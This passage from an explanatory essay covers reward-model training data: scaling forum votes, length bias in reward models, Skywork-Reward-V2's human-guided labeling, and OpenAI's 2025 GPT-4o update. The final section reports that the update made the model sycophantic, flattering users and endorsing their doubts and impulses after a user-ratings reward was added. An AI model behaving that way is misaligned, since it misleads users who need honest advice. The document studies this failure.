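More data steadily improved the models' ability to reject answers that contained deliberate errors or didn't address the question. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved consistently and the smallest didn't improve. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help models of any size.

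Some of the improvement came from correcting the reward models' reliance on answer length, which at first affected their predictions more than it affected the votes. Early in training, one model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the second group rose gradually as it was trained on more data.

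Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar exaggeration in the 2020 summarization project. They asked labelers to make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. More data can help with this kind of bias because the labels contain counterexamples, but it can't help in the same way when the labels themselves are biased.

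The results on subjective tests may be flat because the voters wanted something different from the people whose preferences the tests record, or because the tests are poor. Wang and colleagues found that some tests favored longer answers, which counted against their models as the models became less dependent on length. When they adjusted for length and formatting, they found an advantage for the largest model but still no benefit from more data.

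Performance depended heavily on which site the votes came from. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on StackExchange averaged 71.7 across five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for Reddit and 62.8 for Quora. StackExchange's relatively strict moderation may explain the gap, but the sites also differ in the kinds of answers people write.

The vote margin mattered much less. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart averaged 70.3, and models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart averaged 70.7. A larger margin is somewhat like a majority vote with more labelers, so this also suggests that collecting more labels on the same item has limited value.

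Forum votes worked well as preparation for training on careful labels. When Wang and colleagues trained the largest model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, it scored 64.8% on a test of human preferences and 69.9% on mathematics. Training on the forum votes first raised these scores to 66.7% and 77.2%. The researchers conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on better ways of collecting judgments than on more data of this kind. They also worry about relying on the conscious judgments of a few people, so they do not recommend the 2020 procedure without reservation.

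### Using careful labels to sort cheap ones

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined volume with care by using a small set of human labels to guide language models, which did most of the labeling. They gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets and trained on 26 million of them.

Human annotators first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see if it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and tested it against the human labels. Where it failed, they looked for similar pairs and had language models label those, using human-labeled examples as a guide. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then used the reward models to sort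 through the millions of remaining pairs without further human work.

A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues report that the quality of the data contributed to the results in their experiments, as well as its quantity, and that the human labels and the annotation protocol both mattered.

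This approach gives each careful label much more influence than it had in 2020, when most labels trained the reward model on a single comparison. It also makes the protocol writers' choices matter more. If the human labelers had favored copied text, the language models could have applied that preference to millions of pairs.

### When user ratings and testers disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

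Random error was unlikely to be the problem because so many people gave ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, which is a shared bias if the goal is honest advice. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against favorable numbers, much as its researchers had in 2019 when they read summaries that labelers preferred 96% of the time. OpenAI released the update and started to withdraw it three days later.
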